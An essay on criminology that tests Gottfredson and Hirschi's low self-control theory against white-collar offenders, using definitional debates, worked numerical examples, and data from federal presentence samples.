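# White-collar offenders as a test of the low self-control theory of crime

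## The low self-control theory and what it predicts about business crime

The general theory of crime tries to explain why some people break the law more than others. In *A General Theory of Crime* (1990), the American criminologists Michael Gottfredson and Travis Hirschi attribute the difference to low self-control, a lasting tendency to take immediate, easy gains and neglect the harmful consequences that follow. They think that people with low self-control commit more crimes of every kind when given the opportunity. By the time the handbook chapter *Self-Control and Offending* appeared in 2021, their theory had become one of the leading explanations of criminal behaviour.

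White-collar crime, which is roughly financial or business crime by deception or abuse of position, is the obvious place to look for an exception to the theory. An imaginary nineteen-year-old who notices a parked car with the key in it and drives off, thinking about the next hour and not about the court date, fits the theory very well. But an imaginary executive of fifty-two who meets three competitors every few months, for eight years, to agree on what all four firms will charge seems to have exactly the foresight that criminals are supposed to lack. He has a degree, a mortgage and a pension plan, and the scheme pays only as long as he keeps it going and keeps quiet.

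Hirschi and Gottfredson remarked that the question criminologists hear most often may well be "Yes, but what about white-collar crime?" Three years before the book, their *Causes of White Collar Crime* (1987) offered a single theory for both ordinary and white-collar offences.

### One trait and an opportunity

Gottfredson and Hirschi begin with the nature of crime and infer from it what offenders are like. Their book defines crime as "acts of force or fraud undertaken in pursuit of self-interest" (quoted in Psychology Fanatic's *General Theory of Crime*). This definition includes fraud and does not mention the offender's job or income. Most such acts bring a quick benefit for little effort, while the consequences (arrest, a lost job, a wrecked marriage) come later, if at all. Gottfredson and Hirschi argue that people who commit these acts must give the quick benefit more weight than the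 later consequences.

Low self-control has six elements. People with low self-control are impulsive and want things now. They prefer simple tasks and give up on ones that need persistence. They like risk, and they prefer physical activity to mental activity. They are self-centred, have little feeling for others' suffering, and lose their tempers easily. These elements tend to occur together in the same person. Gottfredson and Hirschi deny that low self-control is a personality trait in the psychologist's sense. In 1990 they gave little guidance on how to measure it, so later researchers had to devise their own measures, some based on questionnaires about attitudes and others on conduct.

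Self-control is also a matter of degree, so a person can have a good deal of it and still have less than their colleagues. It forms early, mainly through how parents supervise a child, and changes little after that, even with a promotion at forty.

Hirschi and Gottfredson distinguish crime, which is an event, from criminality, which is a person's propensity. Low self-control leads to crime only when there is also an opportunity. An impulsive man with no access to a company's accounts, for example, cannot falsify them. The same propensity can show up in what criminologists call analogous acts, legal or trivial behaviour that brings quick reward and later harm, such as heavy drinking, reckless driving and walking out of jobs.

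The theory therefore predicts that offenders will not specialise, and the records of common criminals largely support this. Reviewing the case for a general theory in *Crime and the Average American*, Braithwaite (1993) points out that robbers also burgle and burglars have convictions for assault, a pattern criminologists call versatility. If the same people commit many different offences, a theory of one offence misses most of what they do, and embezzlers need a separate theory no more than bicycle thieves do. Hirschi and Gottfredson (1989), in *Significance of White-Collar Crime for a General Theory of Crime*, went further and called the concept of white-collar crime flawed and misleading.

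### Who counts as a white-collar criminal

The sociologist Edwin Sutherland coined the term "white-collar crime" in a presidential address to the American Sociological Society in 1939. The encyclopedia entry *Crime: White-Collar* (2001) gives his definition, which covers crimes that respectable people of high standing commit through their work. He had mainly business managers and executives in mind. Braithwaite describes the term as a weapon against theories that blamed crime on poverty, on defective personality or on an inability to delay gratification. Gottfredson and Hirschi proposed something close to that last idea half a century later, so Sutherland was in effect already arguing against theories like theirs. Like them, he wanted one theory of all crime, but his held that people learn to offend from associates who approve of it.

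Sutherland also counted many violations that never reached a criminal court. Of the 547 decisions against corporations that Sutherland (1945) tallied, criminal courts made only 49, or 9 per cent. The rest came from other bodies, such as civil courts and regulatory agencies. He argued that much of this conduct was criminal in substance and that business had the influence to keep it out of the criminal courts. Legal scholars objected that only what the criminal law punishes is crime, a definition that would exclude about nine-tenths of his evidence.

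Later definitions start from the offence. Benson and Simpson (2009), in the textbook *White-Collar Crime*, trace the most influential of them to Herbert Edelhertz, an official at the US Department of Justice. In 1970 he defined white-collar crime as illegal acts, which anyone could commit, that use concealment or guile and no physical means to get money, property or some advantage. Edelhertz listed four types: frauds by individuals outside any business, such as cheating on income tax; abuses of trust inside a job, such as embezzlement; offences that further an otherwise lawful business, such as price-fixing; and confidence games, where fraud is the main activity of the business. The sociologist Susan Shapiro later made the abuse of trust the defining feature, again regardless of who the offender was.

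A bank teller takes $2,000 from her drawer and alters the record to hide it, while the bank's chief executive signs accounts he knows to be false. Both are white-collar criminals under Edelhertz's definition, because both deceive and abuse a position, but Sutherland's definition includes only the chief executive. Banks employ many tellers and one chief executive, and a missing $2,000 is easier to find than a false valuation in the accounts. A researcher who samples by offence will therefore collect many tellers, whom a sample based on status would exclude.

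Benson and Simpson see good reason to leave status out of the definition. If only people of high status can commit white-collar crime, researchers cannot study whether status affects how much of it people commit or how severely courts treat them. But when the definition ignores status, the samples include very few of the executives who interested Sutherland. Braithwaite reviewed one large study of this kind, which used more than a thousand cases from US federal courts and covered eight categories of offence. Only the antitrust and securities offenders resembled Sutherland's businessmen. The bank embezzlers and the credit and tax cheats were often people of middling or low status who had gained little.

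The choice of offenders matters when testing a theory about self-control. Getting a job as a teller takes some reliability, but most careers in senior management take decades of steady effort. A sample of senior executives is therefore a much harder test of the theory than one full of tellers and small-time cheats.

White-collar crime, however defined, can also be divided into occupational and corporate crime. Occupational crime is committed through a job for personal gain, as the teller does. Corporate crime is committed on behalf of a company, as when the executive fixes prices. He may profit through a bonus or a promotion, but the money goes to the firm first, and critics dispute whether a theory of self-interested individuals can explain such crime.

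### Five predictions and what would count against them

The low self-control theory predicts that crime should be rare in jobs that select for self-control. According to Benson and Simpson's account of the reasoning, people who cannot wait or persist tend not to succeed in white-collar occupations, so few of them get the opportunity to falsify accounts. The people who do get it have plenty of self-control and mostly don't take it. A high rate of offending among managers would count against this reasoning, and Sutherland believed he had found one. Every corporation in his 1945 tally had at least one decision against it. His book *White Collar Crime* (1949) also cites Lowell Mason, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, who wrote in 1947 that little except luck in a hit-or-miss system kept a businessman from being prosecuted. Benson and Simpson add that between January 1997 and June 2002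 about 10 per cent of the companies on the main US stock exchanges restated their earnings because of accounting irregularities.

These numbers are awkward for the theory but do not refute it. Some restatements involve no crime, and the figures are for companies, not individuals. If four of a firm's 5,000 managers rig a bid, the firm has broken the law, but fewer than one in a thousand of its managers has. On the other hand, the known rate is only a minimum, because the victims of a good fraud may never learn of it. Testing the prediction requires comparing the rate per person in a given kind of job with the rate for other people, and that is very hard to obtain. The selection step is also open to doubt. The sociologist Edward Gross, whose work Benson and Simpson discuss, argued that organisations tend to promote people who are ambitious, shrewd and morally flexible. If he is right, promotion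 selects for a readiness to offend as well as for patience.

The theory also predicts that white-collar offenders will show the usual pattern of age and sex. Ordinary offending peaks in the late teens or early twenties and then falls, and men do far more of it than women. Gottfredson and Hirschi hold that offending declines with age in everyone, whatever their level of self-control, so offences that result from the same trait should follow the same curve. Hirschi and Gottfredson maintained in 1989 that white-collar offences follow it. A white-collar offending rate that kept rising through the thirties and forties would be evidence against their theory, as would a markedly different ratio of men to women.

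Raw counts will not settle the point, because the opportunity to commit business crime also varies with age and sex. Hardly any twenty-year-olds can sign off a company's accounts, so older people would commit most accounting fraud even if the theory were entirely correct. Women held only 16.4 per cent of officers' posts in leading US corporations in 2005, according to a survey that Benson and Simpson cite, and a shortage of women among corporate offenders may reflect little more than that. The fair measure is the number of offences per person with the opportunity to commit them, at each age and for each sex. The arrest figures in the 1987 article do not provide this measure, and Steffensmeier objected in *On the Causes of "White-Collar" Crime* (1989) that the typical person arrested had not offended through a job.

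The theory also predicts that white-collar offenders will be versatile and will commit the analogous acts outside work. Benson and Moore (1992), in *Are White-collar and Common Offenders the Same?*, state the prediction strictly: white-collar offenders are as versatile, and as prone to deviance in general, as common offenders. Braithwaite's example is the Australian tycoon Alan Bond, who he says was convicted of house burglary as a young man, when he already owned a thriving small business. One case does not show how common such careers are. A large group of offenders who commit one kind of offence and otherwise lead orderly lives would count against the theory.

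The strict form is hard to reconcile with the argument about selection, though. If an executive who offends has more self-control than a burglar, he should also drink less, drive more carefully and have a shorter criminal record. A finding that offending executives are less versatile than burglars would then be unsurprising. The theory can still predict that an offending executive drinks more, drives less carefully and has a longer criminal record than his honest colleagues. The strict form should hold for the unemployed cheque forger, whom no employer has selected.

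Benson and Simpson, who are critics of the theory, write that under it the few offenders in white-collar jobs should have less self-control than others in similar positions, though they may have more than street criminals. Most of the argument about executives is about this prediction. Testing it requires a same-position comparison, between offenders and law-abiding people who hold similar jobs.

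Some invented numbers show why. Suppose an industry has 1,000 executives and a reliable test scores self-control out of 100. Nine hundred executives score 80, and 1 per cent of them (nine) commit a fraud. The other 100 score 50, and 6 per cent of them (six) do. The 15 offenders average 68, compared with about 77 for the executives who stay honest and an assumed 30 for burglars.

The fraudulent executives average less self-control than their colleagues, as the theory predicts. They seem to refute it only when compared with the burglars, because they score more than twice as high. The gap between offenders and their colleagues does not depend on the particular numbers. As long as the chance of offending falls as self-control rises, and people in a job differ at all in self-control, the offenders among them will average less of it than the rest, however strictly the job selects. Nine of the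 fifteen offenders here are still highly self-controlled, so the biography of one patient, far-sighted fraudster cannot refute a claim about averages.

The claim is false if offenders have at least as much self-control as their colleagues. To test it, researchers have to measure self-control by something other than the offence. Otherwise the crime itself counts as evidence of the trait that is supposed to explain it, and no result could contradict the theory. They also have to match offenders and colleagues on more than job title, because two finance directors with equal self-control may behave differently if only one has losses to hide. Benson and Simpson ask whether the executives of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, would have bothered with accounting fraud if the company had really been making a lot of money. And if careless offenders get caught more often than careful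 ones, a sample of convicted executives will show less self-control than executives who offend in general, which biases the comparison in the theory's favour.

Finally, the theory predicts that white-collar crimes should be simple and need little planning. Hirschi and Gottfredson say crimes tend to be simple acts that give direct and immediate pleasure, and someone who dislikes effort and delay is unlikely to choose a crime that requires both. The teller at her drawer fits this description. The prediction would be wrong if business crimes commonly took months to prepare, paid off years later and required tedious work to conceal. Benson and Simpson see no logical reason why someone could not use intelligence, foresight and persistence in a complicated fraud as effectively as in an honest career.

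An offence can continue for years without long-term planning. An embezzler who takes $200 every Friday for six years has committed about three hundred simple thefts, perhaps without ever planning beyond the weekend. Even collusion between firms can become routine. In an interview with Benson, a construction company owner who had been convicted of rigging bids compared the practice to brushing his teeth in the morning.

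Price-fixing does demand patience in another way, because every member of a cartel can make a quick profit by cheating on it. In the simplest economic model, four firms split the cartel's profit equally. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one period, but then the cartel collapses and nobody earns anything. A firm that stays loyal takes a quarter of the profit every period. Loyalty pays only if the firm values a dollar in the next period at 75 cents or more today. Real cartels are more complicated, but an executive with three competitors still has to keep passing up an immediate gain for a later one, which is close to the definition of self-control.

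How simple white-collar crimes look also depends on the definition used to draw the sample. Lindgren (2001), in *White-Collar Crime Research*, summarises the official Swedish definition of economic crime, which requires the offence to be continuous and systematic and to take place within an otherwise lawful business. A researcher who used this definition would find almost no spontaneous offences because it excludes them from the sample.

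## Whether the theory covers planned crime committed for a company

The choice of offences was also the main complaint of Reed and Yeager (1996), in *Organizational Offending and Neoclassical Criminology*. Hirschi and Gottfredson had used white-collar crime to argue for a single theory of all crime. Reed and Yeager thought this test was too easy, because it used the white-collar offences that most resemble ordinary crime. Passing a forged cheque is much like theft, so a theory that explains theft will probably explain it too, but the same theory may not explain why an executive fixes prices.

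Reed and Yeager argue that corporate crime causes the theory several problems. It is hard to define and count, and most of the decisions in Sutherland's tally came from outside the criminal courts. It also serves a different interest, because a manager who rigs a bid is pursuing the firm's goals. Opportunity works differently too, since a thief comes across an unlocked car, while a firm gives its sales director the customers, the price list and good reasons to meet competitors. Reed and Yeager concluded that a satisfactory theory of corporate crime would look very different from Gottfredson and Hirschi's.

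### Whose interests a corporate offender serves

Herbert, Green and Larragoite (1998) defended the theory in *Clarifying the Reach of a General Theory of Crime for Organizational Offending*. The obvious defence is that a manager who serves the firm usually also serves himself. A sales director who rigs a bid meets his target, keeps his job and collects a bonus, so he is still committing fraud out of self-interest.

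The theory is also about people, and a corporation cannot be impulsive. Suppose head office sets fifty regional managers the same impossible target and four of them falsify their figures. The target helps explain why there was any fraud, but all fifty managers had the same target, and the theory is meant to explain why these four falsified their figures. Hirschi and Gottfredson can accept that the target mattered, because they wrote in 1993 that they were not claiming self-control is the only cause of crime (quoted in Muraven, Pogarsky and Shmueli, 2006, *Self-control Depletion and the General Theory of Crime*).

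This defence preserves the role of self-interest but is hard to reconcile with another part of the theory. Gottfredson and Hirschi argue that crimes from robbery to insider trading have no purpose beyond the immediate gain from the act. But a manager who commits a crime for a company may wait until March for a bonus or three years for a promotion. Some corporate crimes still fit the theory, since a manager who records a January sale in December feels relief that same evening, but a cartel that lasts eight years fits much less well.

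Yeager and Reed (1998) replied in the same issue of *Criminology* with *Of corporate persons and straw men*, a title that suggests they thought their critics had attacked a position they did not hold. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on what "general" means. If it means only that low self-control makes every kind of crime more likely, the theory allows for pressure from head office to cause crime too. But Gottfredson and Hirschi also wanted to do away with separate theories for separate types of crime. If targets and orders explain most of the difference between honest and dishonest firms, criminologists will need a theory of how they lead to crime, even if low self-control also plays some part. Simpson and Piquero (2002), in *Low Self-Control, Organizational Theory, and Corporate Crime*, judged that the debate had been lively but had not produced enough evidence to test the theory.

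The criminologists David Friedrichs and Martin Schwartz later argued that a person may have low self-control while working under tight organisational control. For example, an accountant's career can look patient and orderly partly because an assistant keeps his diary and his boss checks his work every evening. A successful career is therefore weaker evidence of self-control, which helps the theory because the middle-aged executive becomes a less obvious counterexample.

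If a firm can make an impulsive man work steadily, it can presumably also make a careful man break the law. When a cautious manager signs a false report because his boss told him to, obedience explains the crime at least as well as low self-control does. Conduct at work is therefore weak evidence that a manager has either high or low self-control, and researchers would learn more from how he behaves where the firm is not supervising him.

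### Crimes that involve no temptation

Geis (2000) criticized the theory more broadly in *On the Absence of Self-Control as the Basis for a General Theory*, arguing that people obey some laws for moral reasons, without needing self-control. Most people who have never poisoned a relative, for example, are not resisting an urge to do so. A manager who has never rigged a bid may not be resisting an urge either, in which case his honesty is not evidence of self-control.

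Geis thought the theory could not explain two kinds of offence that involve no temptation. A factory manager who forgets to file a compulsory safety report may have committed a crime of omission. Under strict liability, where the prosecutor does not have to prove intent, a dairy can be guilty of selling contaminated milk that everyone there believed was clean. Geis also listed political terrorism, campaign finance violations and prostitution for a survival income as poor fits, and he agreed with an earlier critic, Jack Gibbs, that each theory should try to explain only one type of crime.

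Replying in *In Defense of Self-Control*, Hirschi and Gottfredson (2000) did not dispute that some crimes fall outside the theory if the law decides what counts as crime. They conceded that some terrorism, some espionage and even some ordinary crimes may serve broad or long-term aims, but they saw no need for criminologists to explain truly altruistic crimes. For doubtful cases, they proposed testing whether the people who commit these crimes are more likely to commit other crimes and deviant acts.

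This is a reasonable answer about the dairy, where nobody used force or fraud, but it does not exclude the cartel. Executives who secretly agree on prices and then pretend to compete are deceiving their customers, and they almost always do it out of self-interest. Price-fixing therefore meets the theory's own definition of crime, and the proposed test applies to it.

The test only works if the theory's defenders say in advance which offences it covers. Suppose price-fixers lead orderly lives outside the cartel. Hirschi and Gottfredson could count this as evidence against their theory, or they could decide that price-fixing served a long-term aim and so was never the kind of crime they meant. Excluding it would protect the theory from any evidence about planned crime, but the theory would then no longer explain planned crime.

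### Hirschi's new definition

In 2004 Hirschi redefined self-control as a person's tendency to consider "the full range of potential costs" of what they might do. *Tracing the Evolution of Gottfredson and Hirschi's Concept of Self-Control* (Dodson, 2009) lists seven versions of the definition that Hirschi and Gottfredson published, together or separately, between 1990 and 2006. Most of the early ones concern long-term consequences.

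Hirschi had come to regret borrowing from personality psychology. Researchers had turned the six elements of low self-control into questionnaires, and he complained that these made it sound as if offenders broke the law simply because they were impulsive and hot-headed. The questionnaires did not explain how self-control works when someone is deciding what to do. He also thought that some of the items, such as "I lose my temper easily", were close to admissions of delinquency, so naturally they predicted it.

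His replacement is a set of inhibitions, the things a person considers before deciding whether to commit a crime. They come from his earlier theory of social bonds, which explained good behaviour by people's attachments to others, their ambitions, their involvement in conventional activities and their beliefs. He thought the main source of control was concern for other people's opinions. Short-term consequences now count as well as long-term ones. A boy who doesn't steal a bicycle because his mother would be upset tonight is exercising self-control, even if he has never thought about what a criminal record would do to his career.

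Hirschi tested this on old survey data from pupils in Richmond, California. He counted how many of nine inhibiting answers each pupil had given, such as always finishing homework, caring a lot what teachers think, and having a mother who usually knows where they are. Of the 136 pupils who gave none of these answers, 73 per cent reported two or more delinquent acts, compared with 2 per cent of the 45 who gave all nine. However, pupils who are already in trouble may stop caring what teachers think, so delinquency could have affected some of the answers.

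Hirschi's new definition could change how the theory classifies the price-fixing executive. He plans for years and passes up quick profits, so he seems to have plenty of self-control in the 1990 sense. But if he thinks only about the market and never about prison, disgrace or what his daughter would say, he is ignoring a large part of the full range of costs, and Hirschi could count him as low in self-control despite his planning.

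However, a typical executive would score very well on Hirschi's own measure of self-control. The adult equivalents of its nine answers would be things like valuing one's career, caring about one's reputation and having a spouse who knows where one is. The same executive might therefore count as low in self-control under the definition but high under the measure.

Hirschi also assumes that the people whose opinions matter to a potential offender disapprove of crime. But in a firm where everyone regards price-fixing as normal, a manager who cares a great deal what his colleagues think has one more reason to join in. Sutherland's theory that people learn crime from their associates would predict this.

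### What the theory still forbids

The wider definition makes it tempting to explain every crime after the fact, for example by concluding from an executive's imprisonment that he must have failed to consider the risk of prison.

Hirschi set two conditions that rule out this reasoning. People must be aware of their own inhibitions, and past offences cannot serve as the measure of them. Bouffard and Rice (2011), in *The Influence of the Social Bond on Self-control*, read Hirschi as suggesting that the costs people consider vary in both number and salience. A researcher could ask several thousand managers to list everything that might go wrong if they signed a false report and rate how much each consequence would matter to them, then follow the managers for ten years. It would contradict the theory if those who later offended had listed as many consequences as colleagues in similar jobs and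 given them as much weight.

This study would be slow and expensive, and most existing tests use young people. Dodson surveyed 257 students on criminology courses, using a scale of social bonds and a hypothetical chance to shoplift, and found that higher self-control was associated with less deviance and less theft. Ward, Boman and Jones (2015), in *Hirschi's Redefined Self-Control*, found that a new measure of the redefined trait had predictive validity among adolescents in the American Midwest. These results are encouraging for Hirschi, but neither study tested executives. Teenagers who skip homework are also much more like the offenders the theory already explained well than executives are.

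Even in the ideal study, a short list of consequences would be hard to interpret. A manager may leave out prison because she never thought of it, or because she considered it carefully and decided it was too unlikely to mention. The researcher would have to ask how likely she thinks each consequence is, as well as how bad.

### Impulsivity, neglected costs and crimes that pay

Participants in the debate tend to conflate three explanations of why someone commits a crime. The first is impulsivity, where the offender gives too little weight to anything that comes later. The second is neglect, where an otherwise patient person overlooks some of the drawbacks. The third is that the offender considered all the drawbacks, gave the future its proper weight and judged correctly that the crime would leave them better off.

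An example with invented numbers shows how these differ. A manager can make $300,000 today by falsifying a contract. If investigators catch her, she will be punished in five years with a $1 million fine, prison and disgrace. She would pay $3 million to avoid the prison and disgrace, so the full cost is $4 million.

A patient manager treats a dollar in five years as worth 90 cents today. If she knows that the chance of detection is 5 per cent, her expected cost is 0.05 × $4 million × 0.9, or $180,000. This is $120,000 less than the $300,000 gain, so she commits the crime if she cares only about the money and the penalties.

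The table compares her with an impulsive manager, who values the same future dollar at only 20 cents, and with a neglectful manager, who is patient but considers only the fine.

| Manager | Cost counted | Value today of $1 in five years | Expected cost at 5% detection | Expected cost at 20% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, counts everything | $4 million | $0.90 | $180,000 | $720,000 |
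| Impulsive | $4 million | $0.20 | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Neglectful | $1 million | $0.90 | $45,000 | $180,000 |

When the chance of detection is 20 per cent, the patient manager refuses and the impulsive and neglectful managers go ahead. Here the theory works as Gottfredson and Hirschi intended, at least under Hirschi's new definition, which also covers the neglectful manager. At 5 per cent all three commit the crime, so self-control makes no difference. The patient manager stops offending once the chance of detection rises above about 8 per cent, while the impulsive manager continues until it reaches 37.5 per cent.

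Patience can even make crime more likely. Suppose the $300,000 arrives only after four years, the scheme needs work now that either manager would pay $60,000 to avoid, and the chance of detection is again 5 per cent. If the patient manager values a dollar in four years at 92 cents, the scheme is still worth $36,000 to her. The impulsive manager values that dollar at 28 cents, so the scheme is worth minus $16,000 to him and he turns it down. Someone invited to join a cartel is in roughly this position.

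A 1994 definition on Dodson's list describes self-control as the tendency to avoid acts "whose long-term costs exceed their momentary advantages". If "costs" means expected costs, the patient manager at 5 per cent has perfect self-control and still commits fraud. Hirschi and Gottfredson could reply that the possible loss of $4 million is what matters, however unlikely it is. But by that standard, anyone who drives across town for a sandwich lacks self-control, because they could die in a crash. The theory depends on the assumption that crime usually leaves offenders worse off in the long run. That is plausible for someone who robs shops every month, but much less certain for managers whose frauds are hard to detect.

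The sum also leaves out conscience, which was Geis's point about morality. A manager who thinks fraud is wrong may refuse to commit it whatever the chance of detection. In 2004, Charles Tittle and two colleagues made a related distinction between the capacity for self-control and the desire to exercise it, which the criminology wiki Krimpedia summarises. The patient manager has the capacity but lacks a reason to use it against a profitable crime.

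A conviction does not show which explanation is right. If a hundred patient managers each commit this fraud, investigators will catch about five. Those five will look in court like people who ignored the consequences, and the other 95 will not appear in the court files.

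## Arrest statistics and court files: who is convicted

Criminologists began with official records, which cover far more offenders than anyone could interview. In 1987 Hirschi and Gottfredson turned to the arrest figures that American police forces send to the FBI. According to the legal encyclopedia entry *White Collar Crime*, fraud, forgery and embezzlement are the only white-collar offences these figures list separately. Hirschi and Gottfredson argued that people arrested for these offences had the usual age and sex pattern of offenders, as their theory predicts.

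Steffensmeier's objection that the typical person arrested had not offended through a job applies to fraud and forgery. Someone who buys a television with a stolen chequebook counts as a forger even if he has never worked in an office. Embezzlement does require a position of trust, but police make few arrests for it. According to the reference article *White Collar Crime*, they made 321,521 arrests for fraud, 118,455 for forgery and counterfeiting, and 18,970 for embezzlement in 2005. Embezzlement accounted for about 4 per cent of these arrests, so an age curve for the three offences combined mostly reflects fraud and forgery.

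Steffensmeier also disputed the pattern itself, finding that people arrested for fraud and forgery differed in age, sex and race from those arrested for most ordinary crimes, and that these offences were not especially rare. If his first objection is right and these arrests have little to do with business crime, their unusual age curve cannot show that dishonest executives are unusual. But it does damage the 1987 argument on its own terms, which depended on the curve being ordinary.

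In the same issue of *Criminology*, Hirschi and Gottfredson insisted that the age distribution was the same and that official statistics were valid enough for many questions about causes. Most of the people arrested had no office job, but Hirschi and Gottfredson had reason not to see this as a problem, because they thought the category of white-collar crime was a mistake. In their view, a dishonest treasurer and a man with a stolen chequebook are both using fraud to get something quickly. On that view, the arrest figures are relevant evidence that fraud in general resembles crime in general. But the usual objection to their theory is about executives, and the figures include very few of them.

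Race was the most contentious part of the argument. Gottfredson and Hirschi concluded from FBI statistics that Black Americans have a higher rate of white-collar crime than white Americans. Braithwaite rejected the inference because most white-collar crime goes undetected, and frauds by people who control large organisations are the hardest to detect. In one of his examples, government audits recover most underpaid tax from companies, but prosecutors almost never charge large companies with crimes. The statistics therefore include many more minor frauds by poor people than major frauds by rich people.

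### The Yale sample

Researchers at Yale Law School compiled much richer data for the large study that Braithwaite reviewed, with a US National Institute of Justice grant for sentencing research. They defined white-collar crime as economic offences committed through fraud, deception or collusion, and chose eight federal offences that fitted. Some, such as antitrust offences (which include price-fixing), require a senior job, but almost anyone can commit others, such as credit fraud, which can be as simple as lying on a loan application.

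*White Collar Crime and Criminal Careers* (Weisburd, Waring and Chayet, 1993) describes how the Yale group drew its sample, and also traces the same people's later arrests. In each of seven federal court districts, including those around Los Angeles, Chicago and Manhattan, the group randomly picked thirty people per offence from those convicted in fiscal years 1976 to 1978. That would have made 1,680 people, but some offences were evidently too rare to fill the quota, and the sample came to 1,094. The group then added everyone convicted of antitrust or securities offences in any federal court in those years, but still had only 117 antitrust offenders and 225 securities offenders. For comparison, it also took 210 people convicted of postal theft or postal forgery, the nearest federal equivalents of ordinary property crime.

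Most of the information came from presentence reports, in which a probation officer describes a convicted person's life and offence for the judge. These reports cover arrests, schooling, jobs, marriages, debts, drinking and drug use. They also include the defendant's account of the crime, often written with a lawyer's help, and an official account, which the probation officer often prepares with help from the prosecutor or the investigators.

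Presentence reports are a good source for arrests but a less reliable one for private habits. Benson and Simpson point out in their textbook *White Collar Crime* that probation officers do not always cover every topic in detail. An officer may well ask a bank manager fewer questions about drinking than he would ask a mail thief.

### Price-fixers and loan cheats

The eight groups differed greatly from one another. In the table, which uses figures from Weisburd and colleagues, "steady work" means unbroken employment for the five years before conviction.

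| Offence | Mean age | Men | College degree | Owner or officer of a business | Steady work | Earlier conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | 53 | 99.1% | 40.9% | 71.3% | 96.6% | 7.7% |
| Securities fraud | 44 | 97.8% | 40.9% | 68.4% | 59.4% | 25.3% |
| Tax fraud | 47 | 94.3% | 27.4% | 33.3% | 80.6% | 37.1% |
| Bribery | 45 | 95.2% | 28.9% | 36.8% | 68.4% | 17.6% |
| Credit fraud | 38 | 84.8% | 17.8% | 31.8% | 42.2% | 45.6% |
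| False claims | 39 | 84.7% | 29.2% | 16.4% | 46.7% | 45.2% |
| Mail and wire fraud | 38 | 82.1% | 21.7% | 28.0% | 48.0% | 40.5% |
| Bank embezzlement | 31 | 55.2% | 12.9% | 15.9% | 36.8% | 22.4% |

The credit fraud offenders closely resemble the people low self-control theory describes. Nearly half had an earlier conviction, fewer than half had worked steadily, and about a quarter were unemployed. Only 48 per cent had used their occupation to commit the crime, which supports Steffensmeier's complaint that much fraud is unrelated to the offender's job.

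The antitrust offenders were fifteen years older on average, almost all of them had worked steadily, and every one had used his occupation in the crime. About nine of the 117 (7.7 per cent) had an earlier conviction. Benson and Simpson report that 3 per cent had an earlier arrest. The two figures cannot describe the same men, since a conviction normally follows an arrest. Probably only the 7.7 per cent comes from the nationwide sample. Both figures are low for men of 53, who have had more than twenty years longer than the bank embezzlers to acquire a record. Estimates of the share of the general population ever arrested mostly run from 10 to 25 per cent.

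Social class alone does not explain the antitrust offenders' clean record. The securities offenders were just as likely to have a degree and almost as likely to own or run a business, but a quarter of them had an earlier conviction and four in ten had not worked steadily. The theory fits the price-fixers much less well than it fits the securities offenders, because price-fixing requires patience and the price-fixers' lives, as far as these files show, were orderly. The Yale group did not collect data on honest executives, so we cannot tell from the table whether those aged 53 had even cleaner records.

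### Middle-class offenders and poor ones

In *Crimes of the Middle Classes* (1991), the book that reported the main results, David Weisburd and three colleagues concluded that most of these offenders held positions "neither far above nor far below the middle". Average Americans had opportunities to commit these crimes.

Benson and Simpson's comparison from the same study supports this. Of the white-collar offenders, 27.1 per cent had a college degree, compared with 19 per cent of the public in the seven districts and 3.9 per cent of the common offenders. Steady work was also more common among white-collar offenders (58.4 per cent) than common offenders (12.7 per cent), though about four in ten white-collar offenders lacked it. More of the white-collar offenders were men (85.5 per cent, against 68.6 per cent of common offenders). Their average age was 40, compared with 30 for both the common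 offenders and the public, though the public's average must include children.

The Yale group's sampling method strengthens the finding. The group took equal numbers for each offence, which gave antitrust and securities offenders a larger share of the sample than they have among people convicted in federal courts. A simple random sample would have contained more embezzlers and tax cheats and looked even less like Sutherland's businessmen.

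Braithwaite accepted the numbers but thought "middle class" was the wrong label for the defendants. A sample that mixes company owners with unemployed loan cheats can look middle class on average even if many of its members are not. More than half of the defendants had no private lawyer. In his view, people at every level of society steal from banks, including poor people (mostly without guns), middle-class clerks and the rich men who own the banks. He thought criminologists would learn more by asking how inequality affects all of these crimes than by studying one class of offender separately.

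Braithwaite's reading fits the general theory of crime better than the older image of the respectable businessman did. If a large share of the people convicted of white-collar crime are young or jobless, or already have a record, the theory may explain them as it explains thieves. But this does not explain the price-fixers, and averaging over all eight offences hides them.

### Arrest records and versatility

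Benson and Moore used court files to test whether white-collar offenders are as versatile and as deviant as common criminals. Their data came from a separate federal project by Brian Forst and William Rhodes, which covered people sentenced in eight districts between 1973 and 1978. Its researchers mainly took the 120 most recent presentence reports from each of the five largest districts and the 40 most recent from each of the three smaller ones, apparently for each type of offence. The white-collar offences were bank embezzlement, bribery, tax violations, false claims and mail fraud. The common criminals were bank robbers, drug offenders and people convicted of postal forgery.

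Benson and Simpson give the number of earlier arrests in these data:

| Offence | At least one earlier arrest | Mean number of earlier arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Bank embezzlement | 18.4% | 0.52 |
| Bribery | 23.6% | 0.65 |
| Tax violations | 42.1% | 1.91 |
| False claims | 49.0% | 2.29 |
| Mail fraud | 65.9% | 3.90 |
| *All white-collar* | 39.0% | 1.79 |
| Drug offences | 72.2% | 3.55 |
| Postal forgery | 82.6% | 6.49 |
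| Bank robbery | 88.4% | 6.85 |
| *All common* | 81.1% | 5.63 |

Mail fraudsters had more prior arrests on average than drug offenders, while embezzlers averaged half an arrest. The overall mean of 1.79 for white-collar offenders therefore describes almost none of them well. Most had no record, and the 39 per cent who did averaged about 4.6 arrests (1.79 divided by 0.39). The same calculation gives 6.9 for common offenders with a record.

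Benson and Moore found that some white-collar offenders were about as involved in crime and deviance as typical street criminals but that a large majority were not, which contradicts the strict form of the prediction. An unusually hardened comparison group is unlikely to explain the result, because in the Yale study 90 per cent of the postal thieves and forgers had earlier arrests, compared with 43 per cent of the white-collar offenders.

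The result is weaker evidence against the milder prediction about people in similar jobs, because banks rarely hire cashiers with several thefts on their records. In the Yale sample, 22.4 per cent of the embezzlers had an earlier conviction, which seems high for people whom banks had trusted with cash. The theory would have good support if only 5 per cent of honest tellers had one, but neither study included honest tellers for comparison.

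The Yale files look more favourable to the theory on versatility. Braithwaite notes that only one in five of the white-collar offenders with an earlier record had a previous conviction for a white-collar crime. The rest seem to have moved between very different offences, much as robbers and burglars do.

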